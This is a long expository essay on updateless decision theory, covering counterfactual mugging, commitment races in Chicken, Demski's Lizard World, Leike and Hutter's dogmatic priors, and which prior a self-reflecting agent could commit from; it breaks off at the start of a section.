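# Which prior should an updateless AI agent commit from?

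## Updateless choice, priors and the race to commit

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. In most standard theories, the agent makes each choice using its beliefs at the time. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai sketched in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong, the agent instead uses the beliefs it started with to choose a whole plan, then keeps to it. The theory matters most where others can predict the agent or run a copy of its program, so much of the writing about it concerns artificial intelligence.

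A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking particular evidence into account. To *update* is to revise those probabilities in light of that evidence. For example, suppose an agent draws two balls from an urn holding five red and five white balls, without putting the first one back. Before any draw, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second ball being red. If the first ball is red, it updates that probability to 4/9.

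A *policy*, which decision theorists also call a strategy, is a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a strategy as a specification of an action, or a probability distribution over actions, at each choice node in a decision tree. An *updateful* agent chooses each action using beliefs updated on everything it has learned so far. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best according to a fixed prior and follows it whatever it observes. Its actions can still depend on its observations, since a policy can include instructions like "carry an umbrella if it rains", but it doesn't use those observations to re-evaluate the policy. The state of belief from which it evaluates policies is called *time 0*, a term from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023).

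### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the case that most clearly separates the two kinds of agent. In a version with smaller stakes, a being called Omega, which never lies and predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000 only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads.

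When the coin lands heads and Omega asks for the $100, an updateful agent gives tails a probability of zero. It sees nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies from before the toss. Refusing earns $0 either way. Paying loses $100 on heads and gains $1,000 on tails, an average gain of $450, so the agent pays even though it knows the coin landed heads.

The figure of $450 rests on even odds. Let *p* be the prior probability of tails. The paying policy is then worth

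*p* × $1,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100 = $1,100 × *p* − $100,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. An agent with a prior of 5% for tails expects to lose $45 by being a payer, and an updateless agent with that prior refuses just as the updateful one does. So updatelessness alone does not settle whether to pay. In Nesov's original the sides of the coin are reversed and the prize is $10,000, which makes the paying policy worth $4,950 at even odds and brings the threshold down to 1/101.

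The fair coin in the story sets the prior, which hides how much depends on it. Readers commenting on *Counterfactual Mugging* found a variant in which no coin sets the prior, with a rival predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and rewards exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. One commenter worked through the problem at stakes of one to ten, the same ratio as $100 to $1,000. If *q* is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, the expected value of being a payer is $450 × (1 − *q*) and that of being a refuser is $1,000 × *q*. Paying is better only if *q* is below 9/29, about 31%. Ruling out No-mega because Omega has appeared would be updating, so an updateless agent needs a prior value for *q*, which the problem doesn't supply.

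The puzzle also arises for people who don't already favour the updateless answer. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the two most common decision theories each give advice here that is inconsistent over time. Under evidential decision theory, on which an agent asks what its act would be evidence for, the agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance before seeing the coin, but should refuse afterwards. Under causal decision theory, on which an agent counts only what its act brings about, it should commit only if it gets the chance before Omega has examined it, since after that nothing it does can change the prediction. Under either theory, an agent that could foresee the problem would want to bind itself in advance.

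### Dai's updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) models an AI as a program that knows its own source code, S. It receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output, Y. Dai treats the physical world as a larger program that runs S inside it. The AI does not know which program the world is, so it assigns a weight to each candidate. It also has a utility function over the ways those programs might run. For each output it could give to X, the AI estimates how the programs would run if S returned that output, and it returns the one with the highest expected utility.

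The AI does not update in this procedure. It uses the input to identify which calls to S it is answering. Programs that neither make such a call nor depend on the answer in some other way drop out of the comparison because the output does not affect them, but they keep their weight. The programs' weights serve as the prior.

Dai wrote the mugging out as a short program, with Nesov's $10,000 prize and a starting balance of $100. An agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure. In the post's second example, the AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from the urn described above, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same as ordinary updating.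 Updateless and updating agents act differently only where something in the world responds to what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes, and Dai soon amended the procedure. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. In the first, the agent finds the best single output for the input it has received. In the second, called UDT1.1, it considers every available mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes

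EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the ways E in which the candidate programs might run, M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements *f*, and U(E) is its utility. The agent picks the best *f* before looking at any input, and from then on merely looks up the answer.

An example from LessWrong shows why the amendment was needed. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that optimises one answer at a time may take the $10 if, under its prior, it would also take the $10 after the other result. An agent that compares whole policies sees that taking the $20 either way is best. "Updateless" normally refers to this second version, which removes one way a bad prior can do damage. The choice in the mugging still depends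 on the prior, since M is still a set of probabilities that the agent must get from somewhere.

Dai also left a gap on purpose. Working out how a program would run takes computation, and no real agent can do all of it, so it will be uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. The 2009 post fills the hole with a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls the question open. (The mugging has a version for this too, in which a distant digit of pi takes the place of the coin.)

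### Chicken and the commitment race

Omega is hypothetical, but agents that can predict one another create similar problems without it. The usual illustration is Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each must either dare (drive straight) or swerve. Each wants to dare while the other swerves, but the worst result for both is if they both dare. The payoffs below are for one driver, and the game is symmetric.

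| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent swerves** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **The agent dares** | 0 | −10 |

Three of these values match the version of the game in Macé and colleagues, where the payoff when both swerve depends on an unspecified ε between 0 and 1. The table uses the midpoint. With these numbers, a driver that can't see or influence the other's choice expects to do better by daring only if it thinks the other will swerve with probability above 18/19, or about 95%.

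In the game that Macé and colleagues analyse, a predictor moves first, and a driver called Alice sees the move before making her own. The predictor has foreseen how Alice would reply to each move and has chosen accordingly. If she would swerve in reply to daring, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If she would dare in reply to daring, the predictor swerves, and she gets −0.5 by swerving too or 0 by daring. So her best policy is to dare no matter what. (Any value of ε between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking.) An updateful Alice cannot carry out this policy. Once the predictor had dared, she would compare −1 for swerving with −10 for daring and swerve, and the predictor foresees this and dares.

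An ordinary driver can gain the same advantage as Alice by making a binding commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of how AI systems might cooperate, illustrates this with Chicken, where the other player's best response is to swerve if one player can credibly commit to driving straight. Just announcing a plan to drive straight may achieve nothing, because players with conflicting interests have reason to disregard each other's announcements.

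When both players can commit, they can run into a *commitment race*, a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. The standard account, which Macé and colleagues quote in part, concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten another whenever it expects the other to yield without retaliating. It will also yield to a credible threat, because once the threat is in place, yielding has the better consequences (unless its reputation is worth more to it than the loss). If two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins.

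In this argument, "first" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, and clock time is only an analogy. Agent A is ahead of agent B if B, when it chooses, already knows or can work out what A has committed to do. Alice acts after the predictor in clock time but is still first, because the predictor responds to her policy. An agent can therefore fall behind just by thinking. If it concludes that its opponent will dare, it has a reason to swerve, and an opponent that foresaw this reasoning can exploit it. This puts pressure on agents to commit before thinking much about each other.

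Such agents would do better collectively if they all learned about the world and each other before committing, but each does better individually by committing early. If both commit early, in ignorance of each other, both have thrown out the steering wheel and each gets −10. The same failure can happen even if neither agent resolves to dare. Suppose two AI systems each resolve, after a little reflection, to resist and severely punish bullying. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides gains in proportion to the most each side could have hoped for. Both standards are defensible, but where they differ, one system will regard as fair a demand that the other has committed to punish, and neither can back down. It is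 disputed whether capable agents would let this happen.

An agent that becomes updateless makes a great many such commitments at once. An agent that binds itself in the ordinary way has to think of a situation, decide what it would want to do there, and find a way to hold itself to that. In LessWrong's outline, an updateless agent behaves as though it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to go through them in advance. Suppose an agent has said it will hunt down anyone who steals from it, even though it would lose more by the chase than by the theft. An updateful agent lets the thief go, because the goods are gone and the chase would only add to its losses. An updateless agent gives chase if, by its prior, few people would steal from an agent known to do so. Macé and colleagues conclude that early AI systems may be under pressure to become updateless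 as soon as possible, before they have thought of much that matters, because being known to be updateless is an advantage in a commitment race.

An updateless agent's commitments depend on its prior, so the same decision theory can lead to opposite policies. In a game of Chicken, the agent will commit to daring if its prior leads it to expect that most opponents will give way to a committed darer, and to swerving if it expects that many opponents are already bound to dare.

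### A network without a stated prior

The theory takes the agent's prior as given. Dai supposes that the AI's code contains the list of world programs and the preferences over them. Macé and colleagues explicitly treat a method for setting priors as an input to their model and do not try to supply one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that earlier work commonly takes the prior to be a probability distribution that the designer gives the agent, which makes it just another component of the algorithm.

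Developers do not build present AI systems this way. They train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its behaviour is satisfactory, and nobody writes down a prior. Measuring a model's prior for even a single proposition takes an experiment. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested whether language models revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. They had to calculate the models' priors from the probabilities the models gave to particular words, and they elicited the priors and the revised beliefs in separate conversations. A figure obtained this way covers one question in one wording, but an updateless agent needs probabilities for everything its policy might depend on, including what other agents are like and how they would respond to it.

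There is also no agreed default prior. Wyeth (2025), in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, doubts that any fully specified objective prior over all possible universes exists. If a trained network came to choose updatelessly, it might take its prior from its beliefs at the time of the change, from an earlier stage of its training, or from its own reflection. These priors might disagree about how often other agents give way, and it is unclear which of them, if any, the network would commit from.

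## Why evidence does not correct an updateless agent's prior

An updateless agent's choices depend on its prior and not on its updated beliefs, so evidence that corrects its beliefs does not correct the prior it acts on. This weakens the standard reply to worries about priors, which is that evidence eventually swamps them and so it matters little where an agent starts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the result: rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data, even if they start with very different opinions. The theorem also applies to an updateless agent's beliefs, but the agent does not use those updated beliefs to choose.

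### When opinions converge

The theorem concerns two probability distributions, P and Q, over an endless stream of observations. It assumes that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. After *n* observations, each distribution gives a forecast of the whole remaining future. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to the same event. Blackwell and Dubins showed that *d* shrinks to zero as *n* grows, with probability 1 according to Q. If P and Q give zero probability to exactly the same events, this also holds with probability 1 according to P.

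QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for students of economics, works through the case of a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. Before any toss, the sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist gives it 8/9, and *d* is 0.99. In the simulation, the coin has a 65% chance of heads, and 386 of the first 600 tosses land that way. By then the sceptic's probability for heads is 63.5% and the optimist's is 64.7%. The value of *d* has fallen only to 0.23, since it covers every event in the future, including what the long-run frequency of heads will turn out to be. (Strictly, convergence for a coin with one fixed bias follows from a different theorem, because both agents give zero probability to a frequency of exactly 65%.)

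Without the condition on possible events, convergence can fail completely. If one agent is certain that the coin has a 30% chance of heads and another is certain that it has a 70% chance, no run of tosses will change either agent's belief, and *d* stays at 1.

An ordinary Bayesian agent, which updates by the rules of probability, can start with a broad prior and rely on evidence to correct it, at least for prediction. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that gives positive weight to every world on a countable list. If the true world is on the list, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The agent can even become confident that all ravens are black, a claim about infinitely many birds, after seeing only finitely many.

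### How an updateless agent uses evidence

Let *w*(ν) be the prior weight of a possible world ν, and let ν(*h*) be the probability of a history of observations *h* in that world. Updating replaces the prior weight with a posterior weight:

*w*(ν | *h*) = *w*(ν) × ν(*h*) / Σ *w*(ν′) × ν′(*h*),

where the sum runs over all the worlds ν′ that the agent considers. An updateful agent that has seen *h* averages the payoff of each action using these new weights. If *h* could not have happened in some world, that world now has a weight of zero and no further influence.

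An updateless agent instead chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ *w*(ν) × V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the payoff of the policy in world ν. The history *h* doesn't appear in this sum, so nothing the agent observes can change which policy is best.

In the previous section's mugging, one updateless agent had a prior of 50% for tails and the other had a prior of 5%. Once they have seen the coin land heads, both give tails a probability of zero. They now agree completely about the coin, but the agent that started at 50% still pays and the one that started at 5% still refuses.

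As with the urn, updateless agents can still learn in many ordinary situations. Leike points out that for the Bayesian agents he studies, maximising expected reward under the posterior is the same as maximising it under the prior conditional on the history, so reaching a history doesn't change what the agent had planned to do there. In his setting, each world responds only to the actions the agent actually takes. If the agent's observations have ruled out a world, policies that differ only from this point on all earn the same reward in that world, so its weight doesn't affect which of them is best. The equivalence fails when the payoff in one world depends on what the agent would do in another.

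Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) and the comments below it contain a worked example. An AI assigns even prior odds to puppies and rainbows being what is really valuable, and it will observe which is correct before it acts. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are what is valuable, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are. The middle column below gives the expected value of each policy when only the contents of the AI's actual world count. The right-hand column also includes what the AI would have made in the other world, judged by the value system that turns out to be correct.

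| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever is not valuable | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless AI's best policy is to look and then act on what it sees, so it behaves just like an AI that updates. In the right-hand column, its best policy is to make rainbows always, even after learning for certain that puppies are what matters. Demski calls hypotheses like the one in the right-hand column "nosy neighbors". One commenter doubted that they make sense, since they require, for example, valuing paperclips even in a world where one values staples. Demski answered that his argument doesn't need them to make sense, because they are mathematically well defined and a broad prior contains many hypotheses that make no sense.

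### Lizard World

Demski's main example applies the same idea to beliefs about the world. Suppose the agent's prior includes some chance that it will find itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake and greatly reward any agent whose policy matches an updateful agent's. An updateful agent refuses Omega, so the lizards reward agents that would refuse Omega on Earth.

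Let *w* be the prior weight of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. On Earth, being a payer is worth $450 on average, as before. The policy of paying therefore has an expected value of $450 × (1 − *w*), and the policy of refusing has an expected value of *w* × R. The agent refuses when

*w* × R > $450 × (1 − *w*).

With R = $1,000, the lizards are equivalent to No-mega, the rival predictor from the previous section. With a larger reward, a smaller weight on the lizards is enough to make the agent refuse. At *w* = 1% and R = $50,000, refusing is worth $500 and paying is worth $445.50, so the agent refuses.

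Now suppose the agent lives on Earth for years and gathers evidence that is a million times more likely there than in Lizard World. Its posterior for Lizard World falls to about one in a hundred million, which makes the lizards' reward worth about a twentieth of a cent in expectation. An agent that updated on which world it was in, but stayed updateless about the coin, would now pay Omega. The fully updateless agent still compares $500 with $445.50, so it would keep refusing however strong its evidence became.

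Refusing Omega is not a strange thing to do, but the example would work the same way whatever the lizards liked. A prior could equally contain worlds that reward an agent for what it would do on Earth with apples, or with other drivers.

Demski concludes that updateless decision theory "solves" counterfactual mugging for a realistic agent only if two conditions hold. First, because the agent isn't born with the right probabilities, it must have lived long enough to gather the evidence that makes it confident it faces Omega. Second, its prior must contain nothing else that bears on how it should respond to Omega, which is unlikely if the prior is broad. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broader prior includes more worlds whose rewards might override what it has learned.

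A commenter objected that the odd worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards some behaviour on Earth there may be another that punishes it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel. He revised his claim to say that an agent with a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind would probably face many situations in which other possible worlds influence its actions more than its knowledge of its own world does.

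The larger the rewards, the more exact the cancellation has to be. Suppose lizards, with a prior weight of 1%, pay $50,000 to agents that would refuse Omega, and anti-lizards, with a weight of 0.9%, pay the same to agents that would pay. Together they favor refusing by only 0.1% of $50,000, or $50, so the agent pays. If both offered $500,000, they would favor refusing by $500, which is more than the $441 that paying is worth on Earth at these weights, and the agent would refuse again. It can't use evidence to correct the small imbalance in its prior that causes this.

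### One coin, every week

In another of Demski's examples, the prior looks reasonable. Omega tosses a fair coin once, the coin lands against the agent, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega then returns every week, forever, explains that it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have handed over the $100 after losing the toss.

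By the prior, each week's payment is worth $4,950, as in Nesov's original. This value stays the same every week because the agent never uses the result of the toss to revise it. (Demski assumes that the value of money is linear and that later weeks count for somewhat less, which keeps the totals finite.) So the updateless agent pays every time. It has given away $10,000 after 100 weeks and about $52,000 after ten years, even though it has known all along that it lost the toss.

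This may not be a mistake. In the comments, Wei Dai found the behaviour fine. Another commenter compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, which suggests that the repetition adds only discomfort. Demski himself came to think that the example mainly persuades people who already share his view. If the coin really was fair, an agent choosing its policy before the toss would choose this one, and its repeated payments are the loss from a bet that was worth taking.

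The weekly payments are harder to defend if the 50% reflects only the agent's ignorance at time 0. According to Demski, one must trust the prior to claim that an updateless agent gives up value in its own branch only when it has a good reason to. The usual thought experiments build in that trust by stipulating a fair coin. But an agent that started with even odds on some question merely because it knew nothing would make the same payments. Even if it later discovered that those odds were foolish, it would have no reason to stop, because it would still judge the payments by them.

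### The exchange between Dai and Demski

Dai's main objection was that odd hypotheses can determine how any Bayesian acts. If an agent has a high prior for a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, it will never eat an apple, even though it updates on everything it sees. Dai asked how this differs in principle from refusing Omega for the lizards' sake, and why a reasonable prior, which would give such beings little weight from the start, wouldn't solve both problems.

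Demski accepted the comparison but thought the updateless agent considerably worse off, because an updateful agent has tools for dealing with such hypotheses that an updateless agent lacks:

- Each hypothesis comes with likelihoods, the probabilities it gives to possible observations, and these determine how far the evidence raises or lowers its weight. An updateless agent's choice depends only on the weight the hypothesis began with.
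- A prior that favours simple hypotheses will tend either to give sensible likelihoods or to penalise the God for the extra description he requires. It has no particular reason to rule out Lizard World.
- People can correct an updateful agent's estimates of how good its options are. Such feedback doesn't reduce the prior weight of Lizard World.

The point about likelihoods seems to me the strongest, though it doesn't fully apply to Dai's example. His God never intervenes, so the world looks the same with or without him, and even an updateful agent can't gather evidence against him. But an agent that lived in Lizard World would presumably see lizards, so an updateful agent that sees none can quickly dismiss that hypothesis. An updateful agent is therefore at risk only from odd hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, while an updateless agent is also at risk from those that its observations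 have refuted.

The argument from simplicity is less secure, as Demski admits. Describing Earth together with an apple-hating God takes more words than describing Earth alone, whereas Lizard World is a separate place that might be no more complicated than ours. But the lizards have to respond to what the agent would do on Earth, and singling out Earth makes the description of their world longer too. The description could avoid this extra length if the lizards rewarded behaviour in many worlds at once. If there is a limit to how much anything can be worth, however, the share of the reward that depends on Earth might then be small.

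Dai is right that a good enough prior removes the trouble. But Blackwell and Dubins's theorem was reassuring because it did not require a good prior, only one that did not rule out the truth. An updateless agent facing Omega needs more. Before it has seen any evidence, its expected reward from worlds that reward refusal must exceed its expected reward from worlds that reward paying by less than about $450. A weight of one in a million on a world that rewards refusal is too much if the reward is above about $450 million. Dai does not think the choice of prior is just a matter of taste, and considers working out what priors should be part of philosophy. If so, an updateless agent has to rely on philosophy for corrections that other agents get from evidence.

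### How a bad prior harms an agent that updates

A bad prior can also harm agents that update, as results about AIXI show. AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by Marcus Hutter, that considers every computable environment and chooses its actions to maximise expected reward. Its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and program length depends on the programming language (formally, on a choice of universal Turing machine). For prediction, changing the language alters the number of mistakes by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such guarantee holds for action.

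The paper's central construction is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy π, however poor, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives it zero reward forever once it departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives this environment far more weight than the normal ones, in a ratio of 1 to ε for some small ε. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the normal ones produce the same observations, so updating leaves their relative weights unchanged.

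Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), since it gets a reward only if the punishing environment isn't real. With ε = 0.01, that is just under 0.01. So the agent keeps to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if another policy would earn close to 1. For example, suppose an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. The agent will keep to π and score one third, although guessing at random would score half.

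A dogmatic prior can look similar to an ordinary one. With ε = 0.01, any program written in the ordinary prior's language needs at most seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic prior's language. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural one.

A dogmatic prior does not always cause this harm. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts well even with such a prior, because no threat about the future can deter it. The problem also does not arise for a far-sighted agent whose prior covers only a certain class of environments, in which it can always return to any situation it has left. Outside such cases, Leike concludes, the agent learns the value of what it does but not of what it never tries, and it can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

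The dogmatic agent never departs from π, so it never tests whether departing is punished. If it departed once and no punishment came, the punishing environment's posterior weight would drop to zero. This suggests making the agent explore more than its prior recommends. One way is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected performance of such an agent approaches the best possible in the long run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends Thompson sampling to ease the problem. Exploring more is risky, though, because an agent that tries everything will also try things it can't recover from.

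Exploration of this kind doesn't help an updateless agent with Lizard World. The agent has already run every test it needs and knows that it is on Earth, but it has no way to use that knowledge when choosing its policy. That is why the remedies Demski proposes change either the decision theory or the prior. The main thing special to updateless agents, it seems to me, is that they can find out the truth and still act on a bad prior, whereas a bad prior can keep an updateful agent from finding out the truth at all.

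The size of this problem depends on how often events in one possible world are affected by what the agent would do in another. An opponent that predicts the agent is a more realistic source of this effect than the lizards. In the game of Chicken described earlier, suppose the agent's prior gives a 95% chance that the other driver is a perfect predictor, who will swerve if the agent is sure to dare, and a 5% chance that the other driver will dare regardless. The policy of always daring has an expected payoff of −0.5, while the policy of swerving whenever the other driver dares has an expected payoff of −1, so the agent adopts the policy of always daring.

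If the agent then sees the other driver dare, it can be certain that the driver is not a predictor, because a predictor would have swerved. An updateful agent would then swerve and get −1, but the updateless agent still dares and gets −10. If predictors in fact make up only 10% of drivers, the updateless agent's policy has an average payoff of −9.

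## Which prior a reflecting agent could choose

An agent that can examine its own beliefs and wants to become updateless must choose a prior before it can choose a policy. (Whether a trained network has beliefs definite enough for this is a separate question.) Decision theorists have suggested at least six sources for this prior: the agent's beliefs on the day it decides, its beliefs on some earlier day, its beliefs with all the evidence removed, a general principle such as indifference, its designers' beliefs, and its own values. A single game of Chicken can show where the resulting policies differ.

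### One more driver

In the Chicken example that ended the previous section, the other driver was either a predictor or someone who dares regardless, a type that Macé and colleagues call "crazy". If the prior probability that the driver is crazy is *c*, always daring yields −10 × *c* on average, and swerving whenever the other driver dares yields −1. The agent should therefore always dare if *c* is below 1/10 and swerve if *c* is above it.

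Suppose the agent has learned the types of 98 earlier drivers, 4 of whom were crazy. It began by treating every possible share of crazy drivers as equally likely. After *n* drivers, *k* of them crazy, its probability that the next driver is crazy is therefore (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is now 5/100, or 5%.

The example also needs a predictor that can read the rule the agent has adopted, including any probabilities written into it, but can't read the agent's memories. The predictor swerves only if the rule requires the agent to dare regardless of what it remembers. A real opponent might be this strict because an agent could claim to remember whatever suited it.

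The condition makes the choice of prior matter much more. Under it, every predictor dares against a policy that depends on the record of past drivers, so the agent's only sensible options are to always dare or to swerve whenever the other driver dares. Without the condition, a policy could list a separate reply for each possible record. Even an agent that judged policies by its first beliefs would then choose, for a record of 4 in 98, the reply that is best given today's estimate of 5%.

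### Today's beliefs

The simplest candidate is the agent's *credences*, or degrees of belief, at the moment it decides. Its credence today is 5%, which is below the 1/10 threshold, so the agent dares.

An agent that can rewrite its own program will, by default, commit from the beliefs it has at the time of the rewrite. If it maximises expected utility, it uses those beliefs to compare possible successors and picks the policy that looks best, and the beliefs then stay fixed as its prior. Dai gives an example in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post by Martín Soto. Before learning how the mugger's coin landed, an agent that plans by working out what it will later choose would, if it could, rewrite itself into one that pays.

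At the stakes used earlier, that rewrite is worth $450. If the agent has already seen heads, the same rewrite would only lose it $100, so it would rewrite itself to pay on future tosses but not on this one. Two copies of a program that rewrite themselves an hour apart can therefore differ permanently on whether to pay for the same toss.

The argument for committing from today's beliefs is that the agent has none it considers better. In a dialogue in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski's opponent argues that an agent must trust its own prior because it is the most accurate description of reality the agent can articulate. The opponent cites Ben Levinstein's work, according to which an agent that judges beliefs by their usefulness in later decisions tends to rate its own highest.

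A standard accuracy score shows why. The penalty for stating a probability *q* is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. An agent that believes the event has a 5% chance expects a penalty of 0.0475 if it states 5% and 0.25 if it states 50%. It expects a higher penalty for any number other than 5%.

Demski answers that this holds only for alternative beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he knows more, without knowing what he believes. She can think the same about her own beliefs next year. In principle, a complete policy could still use next year's beliefs by specifying a response to everything Alice might learn. But she would have to represent today every state that her later and perhaps larger mind could be in, and Demski points out that her current mind may not have room for this. An agent with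 limited computing power can therefore lose improvements it expects by freezing today's beliefs.

It is also unclear whether an updateless agent would want an updateless successor, and Demski knows of no theorem showing that it would. One commenter thinks it probably wouldn't, because an agent's decision to rewrite itself and the later decision this controls can be correlated with different things. A human deciding how a future superintelligence should act probably reasons much like other humans and other evolved species, while the superintelligence making the choice a thousand years later probably reasons more like other superintelligences. From the human's point of view, the superintelligence would then act on correlations that the human's own decision doesn't share. Demski replied that any such theorem will need assumptions, in this case that the world responds only to an agent's policy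 and not to how the agent arrived at it. The commenter thought this assumption was too strong for practical purposes.

### The beliefs of an earlier day

An agent could instead judge policies by beliefs it held in the past. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) develops a theory of this kind, partly in response to a puzzle called Satan's Apple.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any given piece leaves her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would take a large but finite number and stay in Eden.

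Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* recommends acting as one would have bound oneself to act. The agent picks the strategy S with the highest value of

CoEU(S) = Σ *ic*(*w* : S) × *iu*(*w*),

where *ic*(*w* : S) is the agent's initial credence in world *w* on the supposition that it follows S, and *iu*(*w*) is the utility it initially gave that world. The agent needs no special willpower, and it doesn't have to have made a plan beforehand.

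People have asked Meacham why an agent should follow its initial credences when it has newer ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the complaint assumes what it sets out to prove. He is less comfortable about the choice of date. Using an agent's first credences, he concedes, seems as arbitrary as using its last ones. In the game of Chicken, the date decides the policy:

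| Drivers studied so far | Crazy drivers among them | Probability that the next is crazy | Policy if this is time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | Swerve if the other dares |
| 18 | 0 | 5% | Always dare |
| 38 | 4 | 12.5% | Swerve if the other dares |
| 98 | 4 | 5% | Always dare |

Nothing in the record makes one of these days the proper time 0, and the agent may not remember what it believed on them. Meacham has a second formula for an agent that doesn't remember, which averages over the initial credences the agent now thinks it might have had and uses its present utilities. Suppose the agent is 60% confident that it started at 5% and 40% confident that it started at 50%. The average is 23%, so it swerves, even though it thinks it probably started with beliefs that favor daring.

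### Beliefs with the evidence removed

Meacham finds it more attractive to interpret *ic* as an *ur-prior*, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence whatsoever. No date has to be picked. (He also mentions a suggestion by Dennis Whitcomb, to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.)

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines what ur-priors might be. An agent with ur-prior *up* and total evidence E should have the credences

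*cr*(·) = *up*(· | E).

This rule has the advantage of correcting mistakes. Under the usual rule, an agent that misjudged some evidence would apply its next update to the mistaken beliefs. An agent with an ur-prior instead returns to that prior and applies all its evidence again. This matters more to an updateless agent, which could otherwise make the mistake a permanent part of its prior.

The agent would still have to find out what its ur-prior is. Asking what it would have believed without its evidence may not settle this. Meacham, discussing how evidence supports a theory, points out that such questions can have several answers or misleading ones. In an example he borrows from Patrick Maher, an author knows that her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If she hadn't known it was popular, she would not have thought popularity had anything to do with importance,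 so what she would have believed without the evidence is a poor guide to how she thinks evidence works. An agent may also never have been without evidence, because it came into existence with some. Meacham favours treating an ur-prior as representing the agent's evidential standards, with further requirements of rationality on what those standards can be.

Reasoning backwards from present beliefs may not settle the matter either. The agent in the example began with every share of crazy drivers equally likely, which is equivalent to having already seen two imaginary drivers, one of them crazy. Suppose another agent began as if it had seen 22 imaginary drivers, two of them crazy. After the same 98 real drivers, four of them crazy, its probability is (4 + 2)/(98 + 22), which is also 5%. But swerving is the better choice under the first agent's ur-prior, which gives 50% for a crazy driver, while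 daring is better under the second's, which gives 2/22, or about 9%. Both agents would also have been at 5% after the first 18 drivers if none of those was crazy. An agent that remembered only those two probabilities could not tell which ur-prior it had.

This assumes the agent can at least separate its evidence from the rest of what it knows. Its mathematical knowledge is harder to remove.

### Indifference, simplicity and bargaining

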